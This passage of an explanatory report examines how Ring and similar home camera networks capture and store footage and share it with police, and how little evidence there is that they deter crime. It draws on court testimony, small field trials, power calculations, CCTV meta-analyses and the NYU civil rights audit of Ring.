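# How consumer camera networks become infrastructure for AI-enabled mass surveillance

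## What a home camera network is and how footage travels

A home camera is an internet-connected doorbell or security camera that a household buys to watch its own property. Amazon's Ring is the best-known American brand, and Google sells a rival line under the Nest name. Many of these cameras point outward, at a porch, a drive or a stretch of pavement, so they also record people who never bought one, such as neighbours, couriers and passers-by, who are usually called bystanders.

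A single doorbell camera is a household gadget, but millions of them sending video to the same few companies might amount to mass surveillance, the routine collection or searching of information about whole populations rather than named suspects. Whether they do depends mostly on what happens to the video afterwards, which is easiest to see by following a single clip.

### From movement to storage

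A clip usually begins when something moves. Ring doorbells, for example, start recording when they detect motion within about 30 feet (9 metres), according to *Do Video Doorbells Really Help to Deter Crime?*, a late 2023 article in Undark magazine.

In *Fairhurst v Woodard*, an English county court case, Judge Clarke (2021) had to work out what a homeowner's Ring cameras could see and hear. Mary Fairhurst had sued her neighbour in Oxfordshire, Jon Woodard, who had put cameras on his shed, beside his front door and on another neighbour's wall. A witness, Simon Steen, had set a Ring doorbell at his own house to its lowest motion sensitivity and walked past it at measured distances. It triggered reliably at 17 feet (5 metres) and sometimes at 21 feet or more. Clarke found that people walking along the pavement outside Woodard's house would probably set off his doorbell.

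Owners can limit what triggers the camera by marking zones where they want no alerts, such as a busy road, but the camera can still film those zones. On the shed and wall cameras in Clarke's case, movement in any active zone made the device film its whole 140-degree field of view. Several Ring doorbells also save four to six seconds of footage from before the motion, according to Consumer Reports' *Which Ring Doorbell Should You Buy?*, so those models capture images before anything triggers them.

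Home cameras can record speech from further away than most bystanders would guess, but nobody has established the exact range. Steen counted aloud from one to ten in a conversational voice while walking away from his devices, until the app no longer played his words back. The doorbell's limit was about 68 feet (21 metres) and the security camera's about 53 feet. Clarke listed the test's weaknesses: Steen is a solicitor with no training in acoustics, background noise varies from place to place, and clear counting is easier to pick up than ordinary talk. Consumer Reports found much shorter distances in its own 2022 test. *Video doorbells can still hear us, even when we can't see them* (Fast Company Middle East) gives them as 20 to 25 feet, and Undark gives about 18 feet. Roughly 20 feet is a cautious figure for a typical doorbell, though much longer distances are possible in quiet surroundings.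 In its answers to US Senator Edward Markey, Amazon (2022) would not give a number, saying that range depends on placement and conditions. It also said it would keep audio recording on by default. Owners can switch it off, an option Ring added in 2020.

If the owner pays for a subscription, the camera then sends the clip over the home's internet connection to Amazon's servers. Without a subscription, the owner can watch live but Ring keeps no recording. In the United States, Ring stores clips for 60 days by default, or 30 days for the newest high-resolution (4K) cameras, and its *Adjusting your video storage time* lists settings from one day to 180. A shorter setting applies only to clips recorded after the change. Woodard's cameras kept clips for 30 days.

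At this point both the company and the owner can open the clip, unless it is end-to-end encrypted, in which case only the owner's devices hold the keys needed to view it. Ring offers end-to-end encryption as an option, but turning it on disables some features. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Ring had let any employee or contractor view customers' private videos, and in 2023 Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million to settle.

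### From the owner's phone to a police file

Meanwhile, the owner gets an alert on a phone and can open the camera's live view at any time. Woodard also received alerts on a smartwatch, and Fairhurst testified that he once used it to show her a clip of a car moving in and out of a parking space. Owners can replay, download and share any footage Ring has stored for them, and downloaded copies do not expire. Ring can also create a link that lets anyone who has it open a clip, and the link may keep working after the owner deletes the original from the app.

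Camera owners can reach a wider audience through Neighbors, Ring's app for local safety posts and camera clips. Users see posts from within about five miles of home, and Undark put the app's active users at more than 10 million in 2023. Ring moderates posts before they appear. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab had counted about 850,000 posts from some 650,000 users by February 2020. The posts are often harmless, and Amazon told Markey in 2022 that more than a quarter of the content was about lost pets. Police departments and other public agencies can also join and post to residents.

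Bystanders have little control over footage of themselves. When Markey asked whether people recorded by a Ring device can have their data deleted, Amazon (2025) answered that they should contact the device's owner. They can do that only if they know that the recording exists and whose camera made it.

Police can get the clip with or without the owner's agreement. The owner may refuse a voluntary request. An officer can make one at the door, and until January 2024 police could also make one through Request for Assistance, a Ring tool for asking camera owners across an area for footage. Its 2025 successor, Community Requests, runs through the police software company Axon. Some owners have given up the right to refuse, such as those who accepted free Ring doorbells from the city of Akron, Ohio, in 2023 on the condition that they hand over video when police ask.

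A legal demand is a warrant, subpoena or court order that requires a company or an owner to hand over data. Under Ring's published guidelines, a search warrant is the only legal demand that can obtain video, though a subpoena can obtain account details such as a name, address or billing record. An emergency disclosure is a release of footage without a warrant or the owner's consent, on the ground that someone is in danger. Ring reserves the right to make one where there is imminent danger of death or serious physical injury, and Ring itself judges whether the police account meets that standard. When Request for Assistance closed, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, doubted that either Ring or the police could be trusted to decide what counts as an emergency (EFF, 2024). The later section on police access covers how often police use each route and how well the rules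 hold.

Ring generally tells the account owner before it answers a legal demand and after it makes an emergency disclosure, with exceptions for both. Its guidelines don't commit it to notifying the people recorded. Once police hold a copy, Ring's deletion date no longer applies to it, and Ring will preserve its own copy for up to 180 days while a demand is pending. Ruggero Franich, a friend of Fairhurst's who collected her post after she moved out, testified that police told him in October 2020 that they had received evidence, including footage, of his visits to her house on six dates in the previous two months.

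### The companies

Jamie Siminoff started Ring in 2013 as a crowdfunded company called DoorBot. He pitched it that year on the television show *Shark Tank*, left without a deal, and renamed it Ring in 2014. Amazon bought it in April 2018. Estimates of the price run from about $840 million to more than $1 billion. Ring launched its Neighbors app in May 2018. Google entered the business earlier, in 2014, when it bought the thermostat maker Nest and Nest bought the camera company Dropcam. Google sells cloud storage for its current doorbell, much as Ring does. Apple instead announced software in 2019 that stores clips from other manufacturers' cameras in its iCloud service. The Aqara G4 doorbell, for example, keeps ten days of video there.

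On November 10, 2026, Ring announced the Ring Drone Cam, a small indoor drone. *Ring is launching a flying security camera to patrol your home* (McNeal, 2026) reports that it costs $249.99, leaves its dock to film where something has set off an alert, and revives an idea Amazon first showed in 2020. The drone flies preset paths, according to *Amazon Ring's New Indoor Surveillance Drone Is Not Compatible with Privacy* (Guariglia and Budington, 2026). Ring plans to ship it on January 27, 2027 if the Federal Communications Commission approves. *Ring unveils $249.99 indoor camera drone and $999.99 patrol robot* (Inquisitr, 2026) covers a second product from the same launch, a robot that patrols business premises. The drone would film the household and its guests, adding nothing to what Ring cameras record of the street.

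### How many cameras there are, and where

About 30 percent of American households own a video doorbell, and Ring makes roughly half of those, according to the Consumer Reports guide, which dates from after November 2023. With some 130 million households in the country, that is nearly 40 million homes with a doorbell camera, nearly 20 million of them with a Ring. Undark reported more than 10 million Ring owners at about the same time. The two figures are compatible, but the gap between them shows how imprecise the public numbers are, and neither includes outdoor cameras that are not doorbells.

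The count of agencies on Neighbors is firmer, because Amazon has given it to Senator Markey twice.

| Date | Police departments | Fire departments | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | more than 400 | not given | Undark |
| July 2022 | 2,161 | 455 | Amazon |
| November 2023 | more than 2,600 | almost 600 | Undark |
| November 2025 | 2,723 | 626 | Amazon |

Most of the growth came before the end of 2023. Since then the number of police departments on Neighbors has barely risen, but it did not fall after Request for Assistance closed. The 2025 list also had 43 animal services, 27 agencies for homelessness, drug addiction, mental health and related needs, and 157 others, including neighbourhood associations and theatre groups. An agency on Neighbors can post and communicate with residents, but joining does not give it access to anyone's camera. Amazon told Markey in 2025 that Ring has no mechanism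 for giving police a live view.

It is harder to say where the cameras are. In the most systematic attempt to find out, *Surveilling Surveillance*, Sheng, Yao and Goel (2021) trained a computer vision model to find cameras in Google Street View images and ran it on 100,000 images from each of 16 large cities, ten of them American. People then checked every detection. In Boston they confirmed 516 cameras. The images covered about half of the city's road frontage, and in tests the model had detected 63 percent of the cameras present, so the estimate for the whole city is 516 ÷ 0.50 ÷ 0.63, or roughly 1,600. That is about six cameras for every ten kilometres of road, compared with fewer than two in Los Angeles and more than nine in Seoul, the densest city.

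In the American cities, the model detected cameras in commercial, industrial and mixed-use zones at several times the rate in residential zones. Cameras were also more common in neighbourhoods where more residents were Hispanic or not white. An image from a neighbourhood with a 50 percent minority share was about twice as likely to contain a camera as one from a neighbourhood with a 10 percent share, and the pattern remained after adjustment for zoning. The likelihood levelled off above a minority share of about 60 percent.

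This is weak evidence about home cameras. Sheng and colleagues note that most doorbell cameras are too small to make out in Street View images, and that the images often do not show who owns a camera or whether it works. The images are also older than intended, because a coding error selected the oldest one at each location instead of the newest. The low residential figure may therefore reflect doorbells that the method missed. Some cities have also influenced where doorbell cameras are installed. Akron offered its 460 free doorbells to residents of high-crime neighbourhoods, and Shreveport, Louisiana, announced a similar scheme a month later.

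### When separate cameras work as one system

Max Isaacs, a lawyer at New York University's Policing Project, told Undark that Ring's police partnerships let it run a "privately owned surveillance" network without accountability. His argument is about democratic control, since a city council can refuse to fund police street cameras but gets no vote when residents buy cameras and pass on the video. Isaacs also co-wrote a civil rights audit of Ring, which Amazon quotes in its 2022 letter as finding that Request for Assistance posts did not enable "continuous, bulk, and directly accessible surveillance". The two positions are consistent because police can receive footage one clip at a time from cameras the council never voted on.

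Judging how far a set of private cameras has become a single surveillance system therefore means looking at five conditions separately. The following sections apply these conditions to the evidence.

1. Wide coverage: cameras stand close enough together that a person crossing an area passes many of them.
2. Central storage: video from different households sits with one company or a few, so nobody has to collect it door to door.
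3. Search across cameras: one query can run over many households' video, without anyone opening each clip.
4. Identification: the system can tell who a recorded person is, or at least that the same person appeared on two cameras.
5. Access by an authority: police or another agency can obtain the footage or the search results.

Coverage, central storage and police access are partly independent conditions. If the doorbells on a street store video only inside each house, the street has coverage, but an officer would have to ask at every house for the footage. A company with a searchable archive and no dealings with police would pose a different privacy problem. In the United States, coverage and central storage already exist in part, because many people own cameras and subscribers' video goes to a handful of companies, though coverage surely varies a good deal from street to street. Police can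 also get access to footage case by case.

AI can search footage and identify the people in it. Video-language models, which take in both video and text, can find clips that match a written description. Face recognition turns an image of a face into a faceprint, a list of numbers that a computer can compare with stored faceprints. Ring began rolling out a face recognition feature, Familiar Faces, in December 2025. It is off by default and lets owners name people who regularly appear on their household's own camera. Identifying people at one home is much more limited than following a person down a street.

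A condition that fails today may hold after a software update, though, because the company keeps control of a device after selling it. In 2021 Amazon remotely updated millions of Ring devices and Echo speakers already in people's homes so that they would share some of their owners' internet connection with other gadgets nearby. *The PET Paradox* (van Gend, Bertulfo and Gürses, 2024) reports that the resulting radio network, called Sidewalk, covers 90 percent of the US population. Sidewalk is a low-bandwidth link for small devices, so its coverage doesn't show how much cameras can see.

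## Trials and crime statistics on whether home cameras prevent crime

Ring has told customers, cities and police departments that its cameras prevent burglaries. If they do, many people would probably accept some loss of privacy. The direct evidence comes from three small trials between 2015 and 2018, and Ring organised two of them. Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of video doorbells since then, so the rest of the evidence is indirect.

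### Three field trials

In early 2015 Jamie Siminoff, Ring's founder, offered free doorbells and video subscriptions to hundreds of residents of Wilshire Park, a neighbourhood in Los Angeles. MIT Technology Review's *Video doorbell firm Ring says its devices slash crime* (2018) gives the fullest account of what followed. Siminoff hoped to cover 80 to 90 percent of homes, but only about 10 percent took up the offer, and Ring installed around 40 devices, starting in May. In March 2016 the company announced that burglaries had fallen 55 percent in six months compared with the surrounding neighbourhoods. It later gave the period as seven months.

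The Los Angeles police then ran their own analysis, covering ten months from July 2015. Burglaries in Wilshire Park were down 21 percent on the year before. Because burglaries had risen in the surrounding area, the police analysts "normalized" the figure to 42 percent, but they did not share their full method. If they divided one change by the other, burglaries nearby must have risen by about 36 percent (0.79 ÷ 1.36 ≈ 0.58), so half of the 42 percent came from the rise outside Wilshire Park. Comparing an area with its neighbours is a sound method, but the result depends heavily on which neighbours the analysts pick, and nobody has disclosed which ones they used.

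MIT Technology Review checked the city's public crime data for the three police districts where, according to the neighbourhood association, the doorbells were. The districts combined had more burglaries than a year earlier in both the seven-month and the ten-month period. This doesn't disprove Ring's claim, since burglaries could have fallen on a few streets while rising in the districts around them. But any benefit did not last, as Wilshire Park had more burglaries in 2017 than in any of the previous seven years. Farivar put that finding to the Los Angeles police for *Cute videos, but little evidence*, an NBC News investigation from early 2020. The police did not dispute it and confirmed that they had signed no contract with Ring after the pilot.

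The choice of Wilshire Park is another reason for doubt, because Ring donated the doorbells after noticing a spike in burglaries there, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Video Doorbells Help Thwart Burglaries in Los Angeles Neighborhood*. Burglary counts tend to fall after a spike even if nobody intervenes, an effect called regression to the mean. Ring may also have reported its results selectively. The homeowners' association in neighbouring Country Club Park told MIT Technology Review that Ring had run a parallel study there with 200 devices, five times as many as in Wilshire Park. Ring never published the results, and burglaries in Country Club Park rose in 2015, 2016 and 2017.

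The 55 percent figure still helped Ring's business. Ring offered cities in Los Angeles County a $100 discount for their residents on a doorbell that then cost about $180, if the city paid half the discount. More than a dozen small cities agreed, committing between $10,000 and $100,000 each, and by September 2018 Ring had contracts worth at least $420,000. Amazon repeated the figure when it announced it was buying Ring. In 2023, the BBC's *Video doorbells* still described the trial as a Los Angeles police finding that crime had fallen by 50 percent.

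West Valley City, Utah, ran its own test. John Rock, a management analyst for the city, gave video doorbells to about 10 percent of households in an area of 764 single-family homes and used a neighbouring area of 754 homes as a control. The two areas had similar crime levels before the test and shared a Neighborhood Watch group. From September 2017 to August 2018, burglaries fell 41 percent in the area with the doorbells and 50 percent in the control area. Total property crime fell 25 percent in the first area and 32 percent in the control area.

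MIT Technology Review, which calls this the only study independent of Ring, took the result to mean that homes without the doorbells were less likely to be broken into. The trial can't support that claim, and the article itself describes the trial as probably too small for firm conclusions. Ring had also offered discounted doorbells to people in both areas, and Rock couldn't track who bought one, so the control area may have had many cameras too.

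Ring ran its second published trial in Newark, New Jersey, in 2018. *Keeping More Neighborhoods Safe* (Ring, 2018) reports that the company gave more than 500 devices to homeowners in Weequahic and Forest Hill, two neighbourhoods it chose because residents were already very engaged in fighting crime. Ring reported that with cameras on 11 percent of homes, burglaries from April to July were more than 50 percent lower than in the same months of 2017. But according to the city's public data, burglaries fell by up to 65 percent in other parts of Newark over the same months. Citywide, they were down nearly 30 percent for the year to date, and the biggest improvements were outside the trial precincts. Newark's police department told MIT Technology Review that it could not confirm Ring's numbers, and later told Farivar that it had no information about a control group or about how many cameras Ring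 had installed.

### How large a trial would have to be

Burglary is rare enough that a few hundred homes produce only a handful of cases a year. At an illustrative rate of one burglary per 100 homes a year, West Valley City's 764 pilot homes would have about 8. If burglaries happen independently of each other, a count like this typically varies by roughly its square root, here about 3, so anything from 5 to 11 would be ordinary. Chance alone would make the count drop by four or more from one year to the next nearly one time in five, and a drop from 8 to 4 would be a halving like the one Ring advertised. West Valley City's falls of 50 and 41 percent could come, for example, from 16 burglaries becoming 8 in one area and 17 becoming 10 in the other.

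Now suppose that doorbells really do cut burglary by 13 percent, which is close to the average effect of public street cameras. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, known as the trial's power, and accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The number of burglaries that the group without cameras should then expect is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 0.87) ÷ 0.13² ≈ 870

Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard multipliers for a 5 percent false-alarm risk and 80 percent power, and 0.87 is the share of burglaries that would still happen in the group with cameras. At one burglary per 100 homes, a trial would need about 87,000 homes in each group for a year, more than 100 times as many as West Valley City had. Other assumptions give very different answers.

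| What the trial has to detect | Burglaries expected without cameras | Homes in each group for one year |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary halves across the whole area | 47 | 4,700 |
| Burglary falls 13% across the whole area | 870 | 87,000 |
| The same 13% fall, using police records that miss 43% of burglaries | 870 on record | 152,000 |
| A 13% fall only at the one home in ten that has a camera | 92,000 | 9.2 million |

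The police-records row uses a reporting rate from *Surveying Residential Burglaries* (2012), which cites a national victim survey's estimate that 57.3 percent of American burglary victims told the police in 2009. The last row is closest to what Ring did. If a camera protects only the home it is on and one home in ten has one, a 13 percent effect shrinks to 1.3 percent across the area, and almost no trial could detect it. Siminoff says a camera also protects the homes around it. For 10 percent coverage to halve burglary, that effect would have to be very strong, and a trial with a few thousand homes in each group could detect a drop that large. Newark's pilot covered perhaps 4,500 homes, which would have been nearly enough over a full year if anyone had set up a control group.

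West Valley City's trial was too small to reliably detect even a large effect. If the doorbells had prevented every burglary in the pilot area, a comparison of that year's counts in the two areas would still have failed to reach statistical significance nearly a quarter of the time.

These figures are mostly underestimates, because burglaries are not independent of each other. Small hot spots can account for up to half of reported crime in some cities, according to Undark, and one active burglar can change a neighbourhood's count for the year. This clustering makes counts vary more, so a trial needs more homes. But a trial could need fewer homes if it ran for several years, took place where burglary is common or adjusted for each area's earlier crime levels.

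Researchers can test burglary prevention with randomised trials. *Nudging down residential burglaries*, by Crowe, Cooper and Roach, reports a trial of behavioural "nudges" in Durham, England. *Burglary prevention advice letters* (2025) reports another, in which researchers sent households security advice. For one version of the letter, the burglary rate was 1.07 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.59 to 1.95, so the data were compatible with anything from a 41 percent fall in burglary to a near doubling. A doorbell camera trial of similar size would probably give a similarly imprecise estimate.

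Maria Cuellar, a statistician and criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told MIT Technology Review that a proper study would use dozens of geographically separate districts and many more doorbells over a longer period, and would assign the doorbells at random. Random assignment matters because people who choose a doorbell differ from people who don't. They may be more afraid of crime, perhaps with reason, and may already have better locks or an alarm.

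### What posts on Neighbors can and cannot show

Without trials, researchers have looked for patterns in the data that Ring users make public. *The Cop in Your Neighbor's Doorbell* (Calacci, Shen and Pentland, 2022) analysed about 850,000 Neighbors posts that Dan Calacci had collected through the app's data interface. Daily posts grew from fewer than 500 in October 2016 to nearly 2,000 in early 2020. Each post came with an approximate location, usually the nearest road junction, so the researchers could map the posts. They then used spatial regression, which accounts for the way neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, to estimate which county characteristics predict heavier use of the app.

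The researchers then looked more closely at Los Angeles, which is large and racially mixed and has many Ring users. An area's racial make-up had a significant effect on how often its residents posted. After sorting the posts by topic and running a survey experiment, the researchers concluded that users actively frame the people in their videos as criminal or suspicious. They found some evidence that white neighbourhoods bordering non-white ones use the app for racial gatekeeping, or policing who belongs there. Posting rates did not correlate significantly with the city's 2019 police figures for theft, burglary, trespassing, vehicle theft and break-ins.

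Posting on Neighbors is a poor measure of owning a camera, so that last result is weak evidence for Undark's suggestion that the cameras may have little or no effect on crime in Los Angeles. Anyone can join the app without a Ring device, and posts can be plain text. Most owners probably never post, since the data held about 650,000 users when Ring was reporting millions of customers. Even with an exact count of cameras, a lack of correlation would not show that they have no effect. If people buy cameras because crime is high, and the cameras then reduce it, the two effects can cancel out. The data do support the narrower conclusion that Calacci and his co-authors drew, that the amount of crime people report on Neighbors does not reflect the official crime rate where they live.

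Income may explain part of the gap. The Markup's *How We Investigated Ring's Crime Alert System for Police Departments* (2023) reanalysed Calacci's data and found that residents of the richest parts of Los Angeles published 3.5 posts per 1,000 people in 2019, against 0.5 in the poorest. Yet the poorest areas reported 8.7 simple assaults per 1,000 people and the richest 2.4. Thefts from vehicles, a common subject on Neighbors, were not significantly linked to income. Richer areas posted significantly more in Los Angeles, Phoenix, Fresno and Houston, but there was no significant relationship in 13 other cities, and in five cities poorer areas posted more.

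A similar pattern appears on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours that has no connection to Ring. *Lady and the Tramp Nextdoor* (2023) covers about 2.6 million posts from more than 67,000 neighbourhoods in the United States and the United Kingdom, and shows that people in richer neighbourhoods posted more about crime.

Many posts that reach the police as crime alerts don't describe a crime. The Markup obtained the alerts that Neighbors emailed to Los Angeles police between July 2020 and September 2022, and read a random sample of 1,000 of the 13,053 distinct ones. Theft accounted for 38 percent and suspicious behaviour for 16 percent, while more than 30 percent described nothing criminal. A researcher who used these posts to measure crime would, to a large extent, be measuring what worries the people who post.

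### Evidence from public cameras

There is far better evidence on CCTV, the cameras that police and councils install in public places. In 2019 the criminologist Eric Piza and three colleagues pooled 76 evaluations from 40 years of research. They accepted only studies that had measured crime before and after installation in both a camera area and a comparison area, with at least 20 crimes in each. *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023) summarises the results as a relative effect size, which compares the change in crime in the camera areas with the change elsewhere. A value of 1 means no difference, and a value above 1 means crime fell more, or rose less, in the camera areas.

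| Evaluations pooled | Number | Relative effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76 | 1.14 | 1.07 to 1.22 |
| Cameras that staff watch live | 54 | 1.17 | 1.08 to 1.27 |
| Cameras that only record | not given | 1.02 | 0.95 to 1.08 |
| Car parks | 8 | 1.59 | 1.05 to 2.39 |
| Cameras with several other measures | 14 | 1.51 | 1.22 to 1.88 |
| Cameras alone | 36 | 1.08 | 0.99 to 1.18 |
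| Property crime | 22 | 1.16 | 1.02 to 1.32 |
| Violent crime | 29 | 1.05 | 0.95 to 1.16 |

An effect of 1.14 means that crime was about 12 percent lower than expected from the comparison areas (1 ÷ 1.14 ≈ 0.88). Gaffney and colleagues use a different conversion and get 10 percent. They rated the review's reliability as low on a standard checklist, partly because Piza's team had not assessed the risk of bias in the individual studies. The results also varied widely between evaluations.

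Newark, where Ring ran its 2018 pilot, also has one of the longest records of public cameras. The city installed 146 of them between 2008 and 2010. An early evaluation, described in the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places*, compared the areas visible to working cameras with similar junctions that had none. *Can place-based crime prevention impacts be sustained over long durations?* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2025) followed the scheme for 11 years, using a weighted blend of places without cameras, known as a microsynthetic control, for comparison. Car theft fell significantly in the third and fourth years, after a weaker fall in the first two that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08). The effect later faded. There were also weak signs that robbery, and years later theft from cars, had moved to places nearby. A four-month before-and-after comparison like Ring's could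 not have detected any of this.

Some economists are more enthusiastic about cameras. *Cameras are good!*, a 2026 newsletter post by a crime economist, cites falls in crime of about 25 percent in the Stockholm subway and 20 percent under police-monitored cameras in Montevideo, with no sign in Montevideo that crime had moved elsewhere. Cameras may deter crime by making offenders more likely to be caught, which research has long found deters people more than the severity of the punishment does. *Keeping an eye on the villain* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that crime in China fell faster from 2014 to 2019 in cities with denser camera networks. Because cities with more crime may buy more cameras, the study relied on differences in camera numbers that came from having camera manufacturers nearby. The fall was larger for crimes that happen in public view.

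Nobody sits watching a doorbell's feed, so doorbells most closely match the cameras in Piza's review that only record. Those cameras had an average effect close to zero, and the upper end of the confidence interval corresponds to a fall in crime of about 7 percent. Unlike them, a doorbell alerts its owner, who can look at once and speak to whoever is there. But the owner is then in the same position as the British control-room staff whom Gaffney and colleagues describe, who watched crimes happen and could only ring the emergency number. The strongest results also came from car parks and from schemes that added other measures to the cameras, and neither has much in common with a camera on a front porch.

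### Whether burglars notice

A doorbell camera can deter burglars only if they notice it and care. In a survey by the researcher Kuhns, which Consumers' Checkbook summarises, about half of the burglars questioned said they would abandon a break-in if they noticed a security system or camera, and about 60 percent said an alarm would probably make them choose another target. Foot traffic, nearby homes and a lack of hiding places also discouraged them. Burglars may not act as they say they would in a survey, and Kuhns's question grouped cameras with other security systems.

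Read Hayes, a criminologist who studies package theft for an industry group of retailers, told Farivar that conspicuous cameras can deter thieves but that Ring's design was too discreet to do it well. Ben Stickle, a criminologist at Middle Tennessee State University, analysed 67 YouTube videos of package thefts and found that the cameras did not bother most of the thieves. His sample leaves out anyone who saw the camera and walked away, so it can't show how many thieves a doorbell deters.

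The BBC reports that the Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats, a British organisation, has suggested a visible doorbell camera could even attract burglars by marking out a household as having things worth stealing. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Solving crimes

A camera that fails to deter an offender could still help police catch them afterwards, and if this happened often enough it might deter others. Police departments could measure how often footage helps by recording how many cases they clear with it, but few do. Farivar contacted 40 law enforcement agencies in eight states, all Ring partners for at least three months. Thirteen had made no arrests as a result of Ring footage, thirteen confirmed some, two gave estimates and twelve did not know. None consistently recorded when footage had helped identify or arrest a suspect.

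Where figures exist, police have attributed few arrests to Ring footage. Police in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, credited it with six arrests and four prosecutions since April 2018. The city had 728 residential burglaries in the first eleven months of 2019. Houston police estimated more than 100 such arrests in a little over a year. Houston has about 16,000 burglaries a year, so even if every arrest had been for burglary, the arrests would equal well under 1 percent of that number. Most of the arrests Farivar could trace were for minor, non-violent property crimes. In Akron, detectives told Undark in late 2023 that Ring had not yet directly helped with a specific case, though the city's free-doorbell program was only months old.

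About a quarter of the agencies nevertheless believed that the cameras deter crime. Police in Cape Coral, Florida, gave Farivar the most specific case. They signed up with Ring in May 2018, and burglaries fell 27 percent, from 202 in the first half of 2018 to 147 in the first half of 2019. An officer added that people they arrest for burglary say they look for a Ring camera. The drop is too large to be explained by chance alone, but burglary had already halved in Cape Coral between 2008 and 2018, and had nearly halved nationwide. Without a similar city for comparison, we can't tell what the cameras contributed. Police in Carlsbad, California, pointed out that their burglary rate had begun to fall before they started working with Ring.

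British police are more positive about doorbell footage as evidence. London's Metropolitan Police told the BBC that it uses the footage to help solve crimes. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, described a positive impact across all forces, but neither organization gave a count of cases.

Footage often fails to identify anyone. A North Carolina prosecutor interviewed for *Smile, You're on Neighborhood Watch*, a law journal article, said that Ring clips can be too grainy to identify the person in them. Stickle told Undark that solving a package theft requires a working camera at the right angle, a victim who calls the police, an officer who decides to write a report, and someone who then works out who the thief is. Many victims never call the police because it is easier to ask the seller for a replacement. Amazon ships a large share of the country's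 parcels and could compare missing packages with the spread of doorbells, but it declined to give Farivar the figures. Ring told him that it does not track package thefts caught on its cameras.

In Houston, at least, a shortage of investigators rather than video held investigations back. Lieutenant Jack Harvey, who led property crime investigations there, called Ring an incremental change and told Farivar, "We have more solvable evidence than we have investigators."

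## What company letters, contracts and audits show about police access

Arrest figures are a poor measure of how much home camera footage police collect. Better evidence comes from Ring's letters to Congress, its reports on legal demands, its old contracts with police departments and an outside audit that Ring requested. These sources describe six ways police can get a clip, which differ in who makes the decision and what record it leaves.

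| Route | Who decides | Who learns of it | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request through Ring's app | The camera owner | Neighbors users in the area see the request | The public post and a log in the police evidence system |
| Officer asks the owner directly | The camera owner | The owner and the officer | Whatever the officer files |
| Legal demand to Ring | A judge, if it is a warrant; Ring may object | The owner beforehand, with exceptions | Court papers and a total in Ring's reports |
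| Emergency disclosure | Ring's staff | The owner afterwards, with exceptions | The written request that police send Ring |
| Condition of a free or subsidised camera | The city or police, when they set the terms | The owner, on signing up | The agreement and the police file |
| Camera registry or live feed | The owner, on joining | The owner and the police | The police list or software log |

None of these routes involves telling bystanders, though a defendant may learn of a clip if prosecutors use it in court.

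### Early requests and the contracts behind them

Ring first let police ask for footage through a tool called Video Request. An officer set an area and a time range, and Ring emailed the owners there whose cameras had stored video from that period. By 2019 one request could cover up to 12 hours of video from the previous 45 days, across up to half a square mile (1.3 square kilometres). If an area that size held 2,000 homes and 15 percent of them had a Ring doorbell, roughly today's national average, a single request could have reached 300 households.

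Officers could not see who had received or ignored a request. If an owner agreed, the officer received the clip and the owner's street and email addresses.

The contracts that gave police access to this tool also served Ring's marketing. In some of them, police agreed to recommend Ring doorbells to residents in return for access to the platform, according to Privacy International's *One Ring to watch them all*. The agreements contained confidentiality clauses, and Ring wrote or approved some police departments' statements without the public knowing. Ring told at least one department not to show the public how the request process worked. Sixty-two agencies joined the platform in 2018, 696 in 2019 and 913 in 2020.

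### The New York University audit

Much of this detail comes from the Policing Project's civil rights audit of Ring. The company approached the group in early 2020, and the findings were released in December 2021. *Ring Neighbors & NPSS*, by Friedman, Heydari and colleagues, draws on hundreds of pages of internal documents, interviews with dozens of Ring employees and every police video request from three sample months. (NPSS stands for Neighbors Public Safety Service, the version of the app for police and other agencies.) The Policing Project accepted $25,000 towards its costs, later gave that money to charity, and kept final control of the text. But a confidentiality agreement allowed Ring to keep some figures out of print.

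Of the video requests, 25 percent concerned thefts from vehicles, 16 percent shootings and 11 percent thefts from homes. Only 4 percent concerned vandalism, so police mostly did not use the tool for petty offences. But in about 15 percent of cases the officer did not specify the crime, and a few requests mentioned no incident and asked for footage of suspicious activity.

The audit also gives the best available figures on volume. In 2021, up to the time the audit was written, nearly 2,000 police agencies sent more than 20,000 requests and downloaded less than 100 hours of video. At 45 seconds a clip, that is fewer than 8,000 clips, or less than one for every two requests and about four per agency. For that tool in that year, the figures support the audit's conclusion that the requests did not amount to bulk surveillance.

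The download figures are weaker evidence of how much police saw. Officers could watch a clip in Ring's tool without downloading it, and owners shared many more clips than police downloaded. Ring would not let the auditors publish the number shared. A few departments may also have downloaded far more than the average.

The auditors found no evidence that the requests coerced owners, and they suspected that an electronic message intimidates people less than an officer at the door. But their information came from Ring's files and staff, and camera owners would know better whether they felt pressure. One police captain quoted in the audit said that when owners didn't respond, officers went and knocked on their doors.

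Ring made more than 100 changes during the audit. In June 2021 it replaced the emails with Request for Assistance posts, which everyone in the area could see on Neighbors (Ring, 2021). Police had to state the type of incident and a case number, and could use each case number for no more than two requests. Ring's staff checked each request before it appeared. Owners then shared fewer videos and police downloaded fewer, although police kept a larger share of what they received.

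Ring also released departments from the confidentiality clauses, stopped giving cameras to police and began publishing half-yearly counts of legal demands. It promised not to admit immigration or federal law enforcement agencies to the police side of the app. It agreed to stop quoting crime-reduction figures, such as the 55 percent from Wilshire Park, until an independent study had verified them.

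Ring kept some of these commitments better than others. It stopped actively recruiting police, but the number of participating police departments still rose from about 2,000 at the end of 2021 to 2,723 in November 2025. It said it would try to bring in public health departments, but Ring (2025) counted none in its letter to Senator Markey. In 2021 Ring said publicly that none of its devices used face recognition. Four years later it began rolling out Familiar Faces, a face recognition feature. Ring was free to change each of these policies, which is one reason Friedman and colleagues argued that audits cannot replace laws governing the police.

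### Request for Assistance closes and Community Requests opens

Ring closed the request tool in January 2024. *Ring Announces New Neighbors App Features, Sunsets Request for Assistance Post* (Kuhn, 2024) presented this as one of several updates and gave no specific reason. Police could still post on Neighbors and ask for footage there, as ABA Journal reported, but owners could no longer send video through the app. An officer who wanted footage now had to go to the owner or to a judge. The half-square-mile and 12-hour limits had been rules of the tool, so they did not apply to what the officer asked an owner for.

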